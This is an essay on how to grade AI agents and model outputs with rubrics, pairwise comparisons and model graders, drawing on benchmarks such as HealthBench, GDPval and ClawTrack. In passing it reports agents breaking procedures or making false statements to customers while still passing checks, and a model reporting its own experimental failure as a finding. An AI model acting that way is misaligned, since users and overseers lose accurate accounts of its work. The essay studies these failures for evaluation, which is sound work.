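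The rewritten criteria don't fully capture clarity. An agent could meet both by stating the facts in the fifth paragraph of a rambling apology, which few customers would call clear. The writer could require the facts in the first two sentences, but that would fail a good message that begins with some sympathy. Anthropic's criterion about showing empathy is even harder to rewrite, because an agent can meet a requirement to apologise by pasting the same apology into every message. *FinProBench* warns against criteria like these, which an agent can meet literally without doing the work well.

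### How experts built three large rubrics

HealthBench, PaperBench and ResearchRubrics all use criteria that people write and models apply. They differ in who writes the criteria and how the criteria are arranged.

| | HealthBench | PaperBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work graded | Replies in health conversations | Replications of machine-learning papers | Research reports |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 20 | 101 |
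| Criteria | 48,562 | 8,316 | 2,593 |
| Criteria per task | Median of 11 | 69 to 1,963 | 20 to 43 |
| Writers | 262 physicians from 60 countries | Research engineers, with an author of each paper | People with a strong background in science or technology |
| Reported effort | No total in hours | Tens of hours per paper | Over 2,800 hours for the whole benchmark |

The HealthBench figures come from *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later medical benchmark, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey. HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations, and a model had generated most of those conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good reply should contain and negative for a fault such as unsafe advice.

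*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how the score is calculated. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that applies to the reply, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points available. A reply that earns 8 of 10 possible points but also contains a fault worth −5 scores 30%. A reply with enough faults scores below zero. The final result is the average over all conversations, each with equal weight.

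Some HealthBench criteria recur across conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe 34 such "consensus criteria". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI summaries of medical searches. About 85% of those criteria were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

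PaperBench arranges its criteria as a tree. The top criterion is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The levels below divide this into the separate contributions, then the parts of each one, and finally single pass-or-fail criteria. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each criterion in under 15 minutes. Every branch has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours, and each part's score is the weighted average of the parts below it.

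Each of the 8,316 lowest-level criteria concerns whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Only 566 concern the results, though their share of the score depends on the weights and may not be that small. Matching results would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues wanted to give credit for progress towards one. To check the results, they run the submitted code on a fresh machine, so that an agent can't hand in a file of made-up numbers.

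Two research engineers drafted each rubric. After several rounds of internal review, one of the paper's original authors checked it. The process took multiple weeks per paper, and the team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid", even though few people are better qualified than a paper's own author to say what replicating it requires.

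For ResearchRubrics, one person proposed a research request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third checked them independently. Sharma and colleagues didn't let a model draft the criteria, because they worried that reviewers would anchor on its suggestions. The weights run from −5 to +5, and a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory. The score uses the same calculation as HealthBench, except that a partly met criterion counts for half its weight.

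"Expert-written" can mean different things. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks. Their experts did not have to specialise in the subject, although they all worked on topics they knew. That may be good enough for a report comparing laptops, but it is a weaker guarantee than a physician's judgement of medical advice. A reader who sees "expert rubric" on a benchmark should check what kind of expert wrote it. For the refund agent, the right expert is probably someone who has spent years handling complaints.

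### Whether to grade the steps

A rubric can cover the agent's actions as well as the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) argues that it should, because an outcome check can pass an agent that broke the rules, which the paper calls "corrupt success". According to a summary of the results in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), between 27 and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench contained a procedural violation.

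That is far more than the 8 to 17% Rabinovich and colleagues found on τ²-bench, but they counted individual database changes, while *Beyond Task Completion* counts whole trials and includes false statements to the customer as violations.

Anthropic's advice against fixing the agent's path conflicts only partly with this view, since its own refund example requires a call to the identity tool. The shop wants that check for its own sake, because an agent that issues refunds without checking identity puts the shop's money at risk even when the customer turns out to be the right one. The remaining disagreement is about whether to grade steps that matter only because they lead to a good result, for example by counting the files an agent opens before it answers.

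*DRACO* reasonably includes those steps when they reveal failures that the result would hide, or when the result is all-or-nothing and the agent's approach was partly correct.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, go much further and grade every turn of every trial. Their 320 tasks range from office work to travel planning, and a model grader scores each turn on four dimensions:

- *goal alignment*, whether the turn serves the task;
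- *efficiency*, whether the agent avoids redundant work;
- *information utilization*, whether it uses what it has already found;
- *result verification*, whether it checks results before relying on them.

Each dimension has five levels, with anchors written for the task and for different stages of the work. In a task where the agent has to reconcile a month's sales across three files, reading all three in one call is an example of top-level efficiency. Taking ten or more turns over a job that needs three or four puts the agent on the bottom level. Because the anchors differ by stage, an agent that is still looking for its files doesn't lose marks for failing to verify a total.

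A trial passes only if both the result and the average turn score are high enough. Wu and colleagues say this filters out "lucky passes", which they put at 21.2%. In one such pass, the agent spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer.

Another case is less convincing. An agent had to find the volume of a fish bag from a university paper. It opened an irrelevant page on its third turn, then found the right source and answered correctly. The third turn scored 0.066 out of 1 and pulled the average down to 0.662, which was still a pass. But people searching the web often can't tell that a page is irrelevant until they open it. A grader who has read the anchors and can see the whole page may be penalising the agent for not knowing in advance what the page contained.

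The better evidence for grading the steps comes from a training experiment. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 trials and trained three sizes of the Qwen model on 5,000 of them. One version learned from a random selection of successful trials, and another from the successful trials with the highest process scores. The second version scored higher at every size. For the largest model, the average task score rose from 0.551 to 0.637. Since that score measures only the result, the improvement suggests that the process grades reflected how well the agents worked.

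Wu and colleagues also compared the model grader's scores with human scores. Three professionals scored 50 turns from 25 tasks, using the same rubrics as the model. Across the 200 scores, the model's scores correlated with the professionals' average at 0.912, and Cohen's kappa was 0.851. Agreement was lowest on result verification, where it is harder to say how much checking is enough.

This is good evidence that the model applies the anchors much as people do. It can't show that the anchors describe good work, because the model and the annotators used the same ones. Fifty turns is also a small sample from more than 16,000 trials. The paper reports the same kappa, 0.874, for the experts who wrote the first rubrics and for these three annotators, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

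Experts wrote rubrics for only 40 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 drafted rubrics for the other 280, using the experts' rubrics as examples, and people reviewed the drafts. The same model then graded the trials and was also one of the agents being ranked, with the highest process score on tasks without images or video. When Wu and colleagues regraded trials with models from Google and OpenAI, the scores were similar, with an average correlation of 0.81 between graders. This makes favouritism in the grading less likely, but the rubrics could still happen to describe the way Claude works.

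None of this casts doubt on the refund agent's identity check, which the shop should grade on every trial. The shop would do better to keep scores for efficiency and lookup order separate from the pass or fail verdict, at least until someone has read enough transcripts to know that a low score means poor work.

### Expert time and unexpected answers

Good rubrics take a lot of work. ResearchRubrics required an average of about 28 hours for each of its 101 requests. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, so hiring more writers won't always solve the problem.

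Finer criteria make grading more expensive. *FinProBench* deliberately does not split its criteria into single facts, which according to the paper would produce more than 1,000 items for a complex financial task. Its rubrics have between 38 and 49 items. Starace and colleagues expect better graders to need less splitting. If so, the cost should fall as models improve.

The amount of work also depends on how varied the tasks are. A shop that handles thousands of similar refunds can write most of its criteria once and change the amounts, while a research benchmark needs new criteria for every request. Models can do some of the drafting, as they did for ClawTrack, but the results have been uneven. Dhole found that criteria written by a small Qwen model were a poor match for the physicians' criteria, and that the model did better after seeing rubrics for similar questions. Stronger models may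 need less help, but an expert would still have to read their drafts.

The more serious risk is that good work can lose marks because the rubric's author didn't think of it. An expert who writes criteria with one ideal answer in mind can easily turn the details of that answer into requirements. The physicians who worked on *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, reviewed their rubrics for this fault and revised or removed criteria that were too close to the original doctor's reply.

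When an expert knows of several good approaches, they can make the rubric's criteria conditional. *ReasModel* (2026) does this for mathematical modelling problems, so that a report that uses one accepted method loses no points for leaving out another. Suppose the shop also allows its agent to send a replacement lamp. One criterion could then require an agent that offers a replacement to check first that the lamp is in stock. That criterion would not apply to an agent that pays the refund.

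Conditions don't help when an agent takes an approach that nobody foresaw. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, suggests relying more on negative criteria in such cases, because errors are easier to list than every form a good answer could take. An agent could explain the $100 cap in hundreds of acceptable ways, but its likely errors are few: getting the amount wrong, inventing a rule or blaming the customer. Positive criteria are still possible without a single correct answer, although the survey says otherwise. HealthBench's physicians wrote thousands of them for conversations that have many acceptable replies.

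*SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software design, offers another remedy by basing its rubrics on the designs that human experts finally accepted. A proposal earns credit if it matches a criterion and loses credit if it contradicts one. A proposal that does neither is not scored, since it may be a sound idea that the experts never considered. An agent therefore earns nothing for such an idea, even if it improves on the experts' design.

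## The case for expert judgement of the whole piece of work

The main attraction of holistic grading is that the grader only has to recognise good work, without predicting what it will look like. A senior engineer, for example, can say that a design idea is good even if no rubric writer anticipated it.

Experts often recognise qualities they couldn't have listed beforehand. The support manager would see within seconds that nobody should send the rambling apology, even though it meets both her criteria for a clear explanation.

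Work can also fail as a whole although each part is sound. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates would meet this requirement. It didn't tell her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale slips. The agent answered the question, and a good tax adviser would still call the advice incomplete. Now that someone has noticed the missing deadline, a criterion for it is easy to write. (An adviser in a hurry might miss the deadline too, which is a reason to write it down.)

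The third argument is for comparing replies instead of scoring them. Suppose one manager gives two replies 4 and 6 out of 10, and a more generous colleague gives them 7 and 9. Their scores differ, but they agree that the second reply is better. Asking them only to choose the better reply, which researchers call *pairwise comparison*, removes differences in strictness, and the team doesn't have to write anchors for every level. It doesn't remove differences in taste. Strictness was only part of the problem for the essay readers of 1961, because their scores had a correlation of only .31 and differences in strictness don't lower a correlation.

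### How GDPval compares work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built OpenAI's benchmark of professional work on comparisons of this kind. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. The team published 220 of them and graded those as follows:

1. A professional, with 14 years of experience on average, turns a piece of real work into a task. The task consists of a request, any reference files it needs and the professional's own finished work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.
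2. Each model attempts the task three times.
3. Another expert from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more pieces of finished work without labels.
4. The expert ranks the pieces, with ties allowed, and writes a detailed justification. This takes over an hour per comparison on average.
5. Three experts grade each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work to the professional's.

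Evaluating a single model with GDPval's method takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, for 1,980 comparisons at an hour or more each. The criteria in ResearchRubrics took 2,800 hours to write, but a model grader can then apply them to any number of agents. With GDPval's method, experts have to repeat most of their work for every new model.

The comparison wasn't fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the content, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert with strong feelings about AI could sometimes have guessed which piece a person had made.

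The experts also saw only the finished work. If the shop copied this procedure exactly, its manager would compare two replies to the customer without learning whether the agent had verified anyone's identity. She would also need to read the transcripts, which takes longer.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts who judged the same attempt agreed 71% of the time, by their measure. They also trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

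Neither figure is simply the share of identical verdicts. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts x and y is

1 − |x − y|.

Two identical verdicts therefore score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win or a loss scores 0.5. The 71% is an average of these scores. It could mean that experts gave the same verdict in 71% of cases and opposite verdicts in the other 29%. It could also mean that they gave the same verdict in only 42% of cases and never gave opposite verdicts, with one of them calling a tie in the remaining 58%.

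Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who flip coins agree half the time. If they also call ties at random with probability t, and split their other verdicts evenly, the expected agreement is (1 + t²)/2, or about 56% when all three verdicts are equally likely. Chance agreement is higher still when one side usually wins. For example, two graders who each pick the human's work nine times in ten, without looking at it, agree 82% of the time. This may help explain why agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models, which lost most often. Unlike kappa, the published figures don't subtract the agreement expected by chance, so 71% is a weaker result than it appears.

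One expert's verdict on one pair is therefore weak evidence. An average over 1,980 comparisons is much steadier, provided that the disagreements are mostly random. If experts generally give too much credit for attractive slides, hiring more of them won't correct that bias.

The automated grader's agreement with experts is about a quarter lower than the experts' agreement with each other, once chance is taken into account. Chance agreement is 50%, so the experts' 71% is 21 points above chance and the grader's 66% is 16 points above. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts. The grader uses GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when it judged capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. It also had no internet access and struggled with sounds other than speech. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks and still recommends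 human experts.

### What a win rate leaves out

The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 won 39.0%, not counting ties. The two numbers aren't comparable, because a win rate depends on how ties are counted. An agent that wins 30 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 40 scores 30%, 45% or 60%, depending on whether a tie counts as nothing, half a win or a full win. Counting ties as wins also makes an agent look closer to parity with the professionals than it is. An agent as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so if 10% of comparisons were ties, it would win or tie 55% of them overall.

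The opponent matters even more. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of such contests, each competitor has a strength s, and A beats B with probability

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Suppose the refund agent has strength 2. It wins 67% of comparisons against a new employee of strength 1 but 33% against a veteran of strength 4, even though the agent and its replies are the same.

Doubling everyone's strength leaves every win rate unchanged, so win rates alone can't show whether two replies are both excellent or both useless. If the shop's staff routinely forget to explain the cap, an agent can beat them most of the time and still annoy most of its customers.

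GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, which is an unusually meaningful baseline because an employer might have paid for it. But the standard varies with the professional who wrote each task. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong models, so that scores never reach a ceiling. That would keep the comparison difficult, but a 45% win rate against last year's baseline would then mean something different from 45% against this year's.

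The paper does contain a direct test of whether losing work was usable. Other experts rated the pieces by GPT-5 that had lost to a human:

- About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis.
- About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous.
- Just under half were "acceptable but subpar".
- About 23% disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work.

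So a second expert judged most of the losing work usable. Two agents could have the same win rate even if one loses because its reports lack a little detail and the other because it recommends fraud. An employer would care more about that difference than about a few points of win rate.

Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless use the win rate as a stand-in for usable work when they estimate savings. In their simplest scenario, an expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the whole task if the model didn't win. With GPT-5, this makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. The estimate includes a full redo even for work that needed only small changes or none. It also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, as the paper acknowledges, so the true saving could be higher or lower.

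The remedy is to ask the expert, after they choose the better piece, whether they would use it. This adds little time, because they have already spent an hour on the files. The shop's manager could say that she prefers reply B but would send neither.

### Grading against an employer's standard

Much stronger models have replaced those in the 2025 study. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and focuses on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. This disagreement is about what the score should represent, so better grading wouldn't settle it.

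The research group Epoch AI avoided the question by testing agents on its own work, where it already knows what it expects from staff. The October round gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

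*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of rubric items their work met, using the items Epoch would use to evaluate an employee. The method is therefore a hybrid, in which people judge the work and record their verdicts in an itemised rubric, but the pass mark is an employer's overall standard. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

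By that standard, 65% is a failure. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it, and that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was studying so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A grader could give it credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing up a finding, even though the conclusion was worthless.

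Judging the whole piece of work matters for design too. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style and still crammed so much information into a graphic that it failed to communicate. Epoch's own designer produced a simple chart. A criterion against clutter would help, but somebody would still have to decide when a graphic contains too much information.

An absolute standard also shows when an agent has become good enough. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A win rate wouldn't have shown that the agent was good enough, because an acceptable chart can keep losing to a beautiful one.

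*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

A top rank on the index shows that a model does better than its rivals on benchmarks but, like a win rate, it doesn't show that an employer could use the model's work. Epoch's verdict is also limited, because it reflects one organisation's trade and house style, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back.

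### Asking graders for their reasons

The usual objection to holistic grading is that nobody can audit it. If an expert says only "the second one is better," an engineer can't tell what to fix, and a critic has no reasoning to dispute.

Graders can write down their reasons, however, and those given by GDPval's experts were specific enough to act on. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped these reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. They then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before finishing. Stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 points. The team improved the software around the model at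 the same time, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

Graders' written reasons have limits. A grader may choose on instinct and find the reason afterwards. The sorting allowed only one cause per loss and left the cause blank when the explanation was unclear, so it can't show when several small faults added up to a loss. An auditor can confirm that a total on page three is wrong, but not that this error should have outweighed a much better layout on every other page.

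Experts' reasons are still useful when they disagree. Suppose two managers compare the same pair of refund replies and choose differently. If only one of them noticed that the first reply doesn't mention the cap, the other can look again and may change her mind. If both noticed but only one thinks it matters, the shop has to decide what it owes a customer who is $40 short.

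## Do more criteria and finer scales make grading more accurate?

The shop's manager could give a grader ten criteria for the refund agent, or one paragraph describing a good trial. The usual advice for model graders is to split the standard into separate criteria. Anthropic recommends a separate grader for each dimension, and Rao and Callison-Burch designed Autorubric to grade each criterion in a separate model call. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian users' chats, explains that judging one criterion is simpler than combining many qualities into one number, which takes a strong model.

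*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), published in April by the research organisation RAND, gives the opposite advice. It recommends one rubric in one prompt as the default, because splitting the rubric into weighted parts made the scores less accurate. It also reports that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that range is not the increase in error from splitting a rubric.

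### What RAND compared

The study tested five methods:

- *Single rubric*: one prompt contains the instructions, the task, a description of every score and the response. The model returns one score.
- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples. The grader then uses the longer version.
- *List of items*: the model grades each required element in its own call as 0 or 1, and code adds up the results.
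- *Criteria decomposition*: a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, each with its own levels. An algorithm then chooses the weights that give the least error on 85 model-written examples.
- *Prompt optimisation*: a program called DSPy repeatedly rewords the instructions to reduce error on model-written examples.

Dev and colleagues had five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) grade four datasets that experts had already graded. They measured error as the average gap between the model's score and the experts' score, expressed as a share of the scale.

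The 9 to 25 points come from comparing these models with two weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading. Both also used a single rubric, so the figure shows only the benefit of a better model. Comparing methods within the same model is the useful test of whether to split a rubric. Each range below covers the five models.

| Dataset | Error with a single rubric | Error with a split rubric | Method of splitting |
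|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE: 235 school essays | 11.9–13.6% | 13.6–18.0% | Criteria decomposition |
| HarmBench: 596 replies to harmful requests | 9.8–14.6% | 19.6–38.7% | Criteria decomposition |
| BioTAQ: 48 answers about biology techniques | 12.0–26.3% | 13.6–15.5% | List of items |
| TwistDNA: 70 runs by agents ordering DNA | 3.8–10.5% | 7.6–13.1% | List of items |

Criteria decomposition did worse with every model on both datasets, by 0.2 to 4.4 points on the essays and by 9 to 25 points on HarmBench. On BioTAQ, the list of items helped the three smaller models, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, but it slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On the agent runs, it hurt all five models.

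Some of the gap probably comes from how RAND split the rubrics. For the essays, the single rubric was the experts' own, word for word, while the decomposed version was a model's reinterpretation of it. In one version printed in the report, the algorithm gave 49% of the weight to structure and coherence and only 15% to evidence, which is odd for persuasive writing. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fit the model-written examples too closely. Their results support this. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, decomposed rubrics of the size they chose had an error of 8 or 9% on model-written essays and 14.2% on real ones.

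HarmBench may be poorly suited to a rubric split into subcriteria. A reply that refuses the harmful request should score zero, but a weighted sum over nine subcriteria can still put it above zero.

The other elaborate methods also failed in ways that have little to do with the number of criteria. The optimised essay prompt in the report's appendix uses a scale from 1 to 4, although the experts scored from 1 to 6. On HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of almost exactly 43.7% with the rewritten rubric, which suggests that something in the new prompt pushed all four towards the same scores.

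The evidence for agents is limited. TwistDNA is the only agent dataset, a single expert graded each run, and the study didn't test criteria decomposition on it. The models are also several generations old. RAND left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because they cost more and their results are harder to reproduce. A current model might handle a long rubric in one prompt better, or apply a split rubric more sensibly. RAND's advice is still a useful warning against having a model break up a rubric that already works.

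### Three decisions that look like one

"Splitting a rubric" can mean writing the criteria separately, grading them in separate calls, or adding up the verdicts. A team can do one without the others. For the refund explanation, a grader could read the criteria for the amount and the reason together and give one score out of five. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) do this in *Judging the Judges* when they train models on medical and science questions. Their grader reads a list of weighted criteria and returns a single rating, without adding up separate scores. The refund grader could also give a verdict on each criterion in one call. Or it could grade them in two calls, and the shop could report both verdicts without a total.

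The best evidence is for specific criteria, which isn't quite the same as having more of them. In Dhole's test on HealthBench, criteria written for each question worked best. A set of 37 criteria shared across many questions also beat having no rubric, but Dhole doesn't report the same for HealthBench's five general dimensions.

The test changed the grading procedure as well as the wording, though. The grader gave one overall score when it had no rubric, but with a rubric it judged one criterion at a time and code added up the points. Some of the benefit could come from that procedure.

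Grading each criterion in a separate call is meant to keep the grader's early impression from influencing every verdict. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It compared how models and people ranked the same work using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

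One test used yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.464 when each question had its own call to 0.167 when all the questions were in one call, because the model answered yes to nearly everything. Llama's results were almost the same.

The effect was weaker, and sometimes reversed, on student essays. For two of the three essay topics, GPT-4o's content grades agreed significantly more with people's grades when it graded all the criteria together.

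Newer models may depend less on separate calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 verdicts about chemistry answers, medical replies, essays and conversations. The models graded either one criterion per call or the whole rubric in one call, giving a verdict on each criterion both ways. The paper's main conclusions about how well models match human verdicts were the same either way. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the models and 1.2 times as much for the third. None of the material was an agent transcript, which can be far longer, so the result may not hold for the shop's agent.

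Grading each criterion in a separate call can also cause graders to miss omissions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study in which graders that read a whole detailed rubric did better than one-criterion graders on tasks that needed complete answers. A grader that checks only whether the tax adviser applied the two-year rule correctly has no reason to notice that the client's deadline is missing.

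In the instruction-following data, the same three experts both answered the yes-or-no questions and rated each response from 1 to 5. Huynh and colleagues found that ranking the responses by the experts' share of yes answers agreed with their overall ratings at only 0.534. The experts evidently cared about some instructions more than others, which a simple count ignores. So a model grading the responses could answer every question as the experts did and still produce totals that don't match their overall ratings.

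For the essays, Huynh and colleagues used a stricter way of combining criteria. They counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights, but a single disagreement about grammar can change the result.

One advantage of adding criterion scores is that random errors partly cancel. If a grader's errors on n equally weighted criteria are independent and about the same size, the typical error in the average is smaller by a factor of √n, so with nine criteria it is a third as large. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student answers in economics and medicine, found this smoothing in its total scores. The errors don't cancel if the grader says yes to every criterion, and a steady total can hide frequent errors on the identity check.

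Huynh and colleagues also looked at how complicated the original rubric was. For one essay topic, each level of the overall rubric combined several requirements, and GPT-4o agreed with people more on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. The other two topics had simpler rubrics, and agreement was higher on the overall score than on most of the separate criteria. This makes sense, since splitting a paragraph that already describes one clear judgement should help little. But Llama didn't show the pattern, and agreement about an overall score isn't strictly comparable with agreement about grammar.

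### Pass or fail, or several levels

Suppose one of the manager's criteria is how well the agent explains the refund. She can ask for a pass or fail, or for a score from 1 to 5.

A grader may match the reference less often on a scale with several levels than on a pass-or-fail one, but still come close. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric by having Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 model-written conversations. On factual accuracy, the only pass-or-fail criterion, the grader matched the reference verdict 87% of the time. On four criteria with several levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact reference level 38 to 58% of the time and was within one level 85 to 93% of the time.

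Counting only exact matches makes finer scales look less accurate than they are. Suppose the five levels are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. A grader that is exactly right half the time and within one level 90% of the time is off by 25 points in 40% of cases and by at least 50 points in the other 10%, so its average error is at least 15 points. A pass-or-fail grader that is right 87% of the time is off by 100 points in 13% of cases, so its average error is 13 points. The two formats are therefore closer in accuracy than their exact-match rates of 50% and 87% suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that one pass-or-fail criterion isn't enough to show that the format itself is more reliable, since checking facts may be easier than judging naturalness.

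*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* found no drop in agreement with human graders on criteria with more than two levels. Very fine scales seem less useful. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings by people and models on three scales and found that they agreed most on a 0 to 5 scale and least on a 0 to 10 scale. The pattern varied between benchmarks, so a 0 to 5 scale is only a reasonable starting point.

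The only test on agents concerns a middle level between right and wrong. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests model graders on agents' tool calls, let them answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers reduced this scale to right or wrong by counting every 0.5 as correct, the new ranking of the graders was unrelated to the old one. They recommend keeping three levels. However, their conversion favored the graders that answered 0.5 most often. GPT-5.4, which had done so in 28.2% of cases, gained 11.9 points. The result shows that the 0.5 answers carry information, but not how the graders would have done if they had been forced to choose between right and wrong.

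A middle level can also be ambiguous. On the refund explanation, 0.5 might mean that the agent gave the amount without the reason, or that the grader couldn't tell. Autorubric has a separate "cannot assess" verdict for the second case, which is better than counting uncertainty as half a success.

### What anchors add

Adding levels to a scale means someone has to define what separates a 3 from a 4, and written descriptions may not be enough. In one part of the *Decision Models* study, models graded language learners' essays using a description of each level but no sample essays. They gave the same level as the human raters 14 to 30% of the time, while an individual rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. On average, the models placed the essays about one level too low, whether they graded one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once.

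Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written rubric left out, such as how many small errors a top essay may contain. Sample essays might have conveyed those conventions, but the study didn't try them. Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because another grader, Perplexity's Decider, reached 51% with the same descriptions. Decider is trained to choose between fixed answers.

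Examples scored by people usually help, but often only slightly. Huynh and colleagues added three scored essays and some context to each criterion and graded the criteria separately. For one essay topic, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on word choice from 0.439 to 0.554. Grading the criteria separately had only raised it to 0.452, so most of the gain came from the examples and context. On 819 verdicts about chemistry answers, five examples raised Autorubric's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but introducing 32 new errors.

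The explanation attached to an example may matter as much as the example. Huynh and colleagues cut the sample essays in the overall rubrics from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell for the two topics whose samples included reasons for their scores and rose for the one whose samples had only scores. Three topics are too few to be sure, but an anchor with a reason for its score is also more useful to a human grader.

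Having a model elaborate the rubric can make grading much worse. This sometimes happened with RAND's rewritten rubrics, and also with the model-expanded criteria in ResearchRubrics. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human verdicts made model graders agree more with one another but no more with people. The shop's manager should take her anchors from real transcripts she has graded.

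### When the numbers change the verdict

The number assigned to a rubric level is supposed to be only a label. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model graders treat it that way by reversing the numbering, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and leaving the descriptions unchanged. A grader that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict with either numbering, after a reversed score s on a five-level scale is converted back to 6 − s.

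Model graders also change their minds between identical runs, so the study subtracts that effect:

deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run).

When GPT-4o mini graded summaries, two normal runs agreed 90% of the time, but a normal and a reversed run agreed only 65% of the time, a deficit of 25 points. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%, a deficit of 4 points. The deficit exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. The larger of two Qwen models had the larger deficit on four of the five benchmarks, so a larger model isn't necessarily more consistent.

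Few people would number a scale this way, and a person might make mistakes with it too. But GPT-4o mini was fairly consistent on the reversed scale, with two runs agreeing 87% of the time on the summaries used for that check, so it wasn't simply guessing. Its verdicts differed from the equally consistent ones it gave on the normal scale. On another benchmark, reversing the scale changed which system two of the seven graders ranked first.

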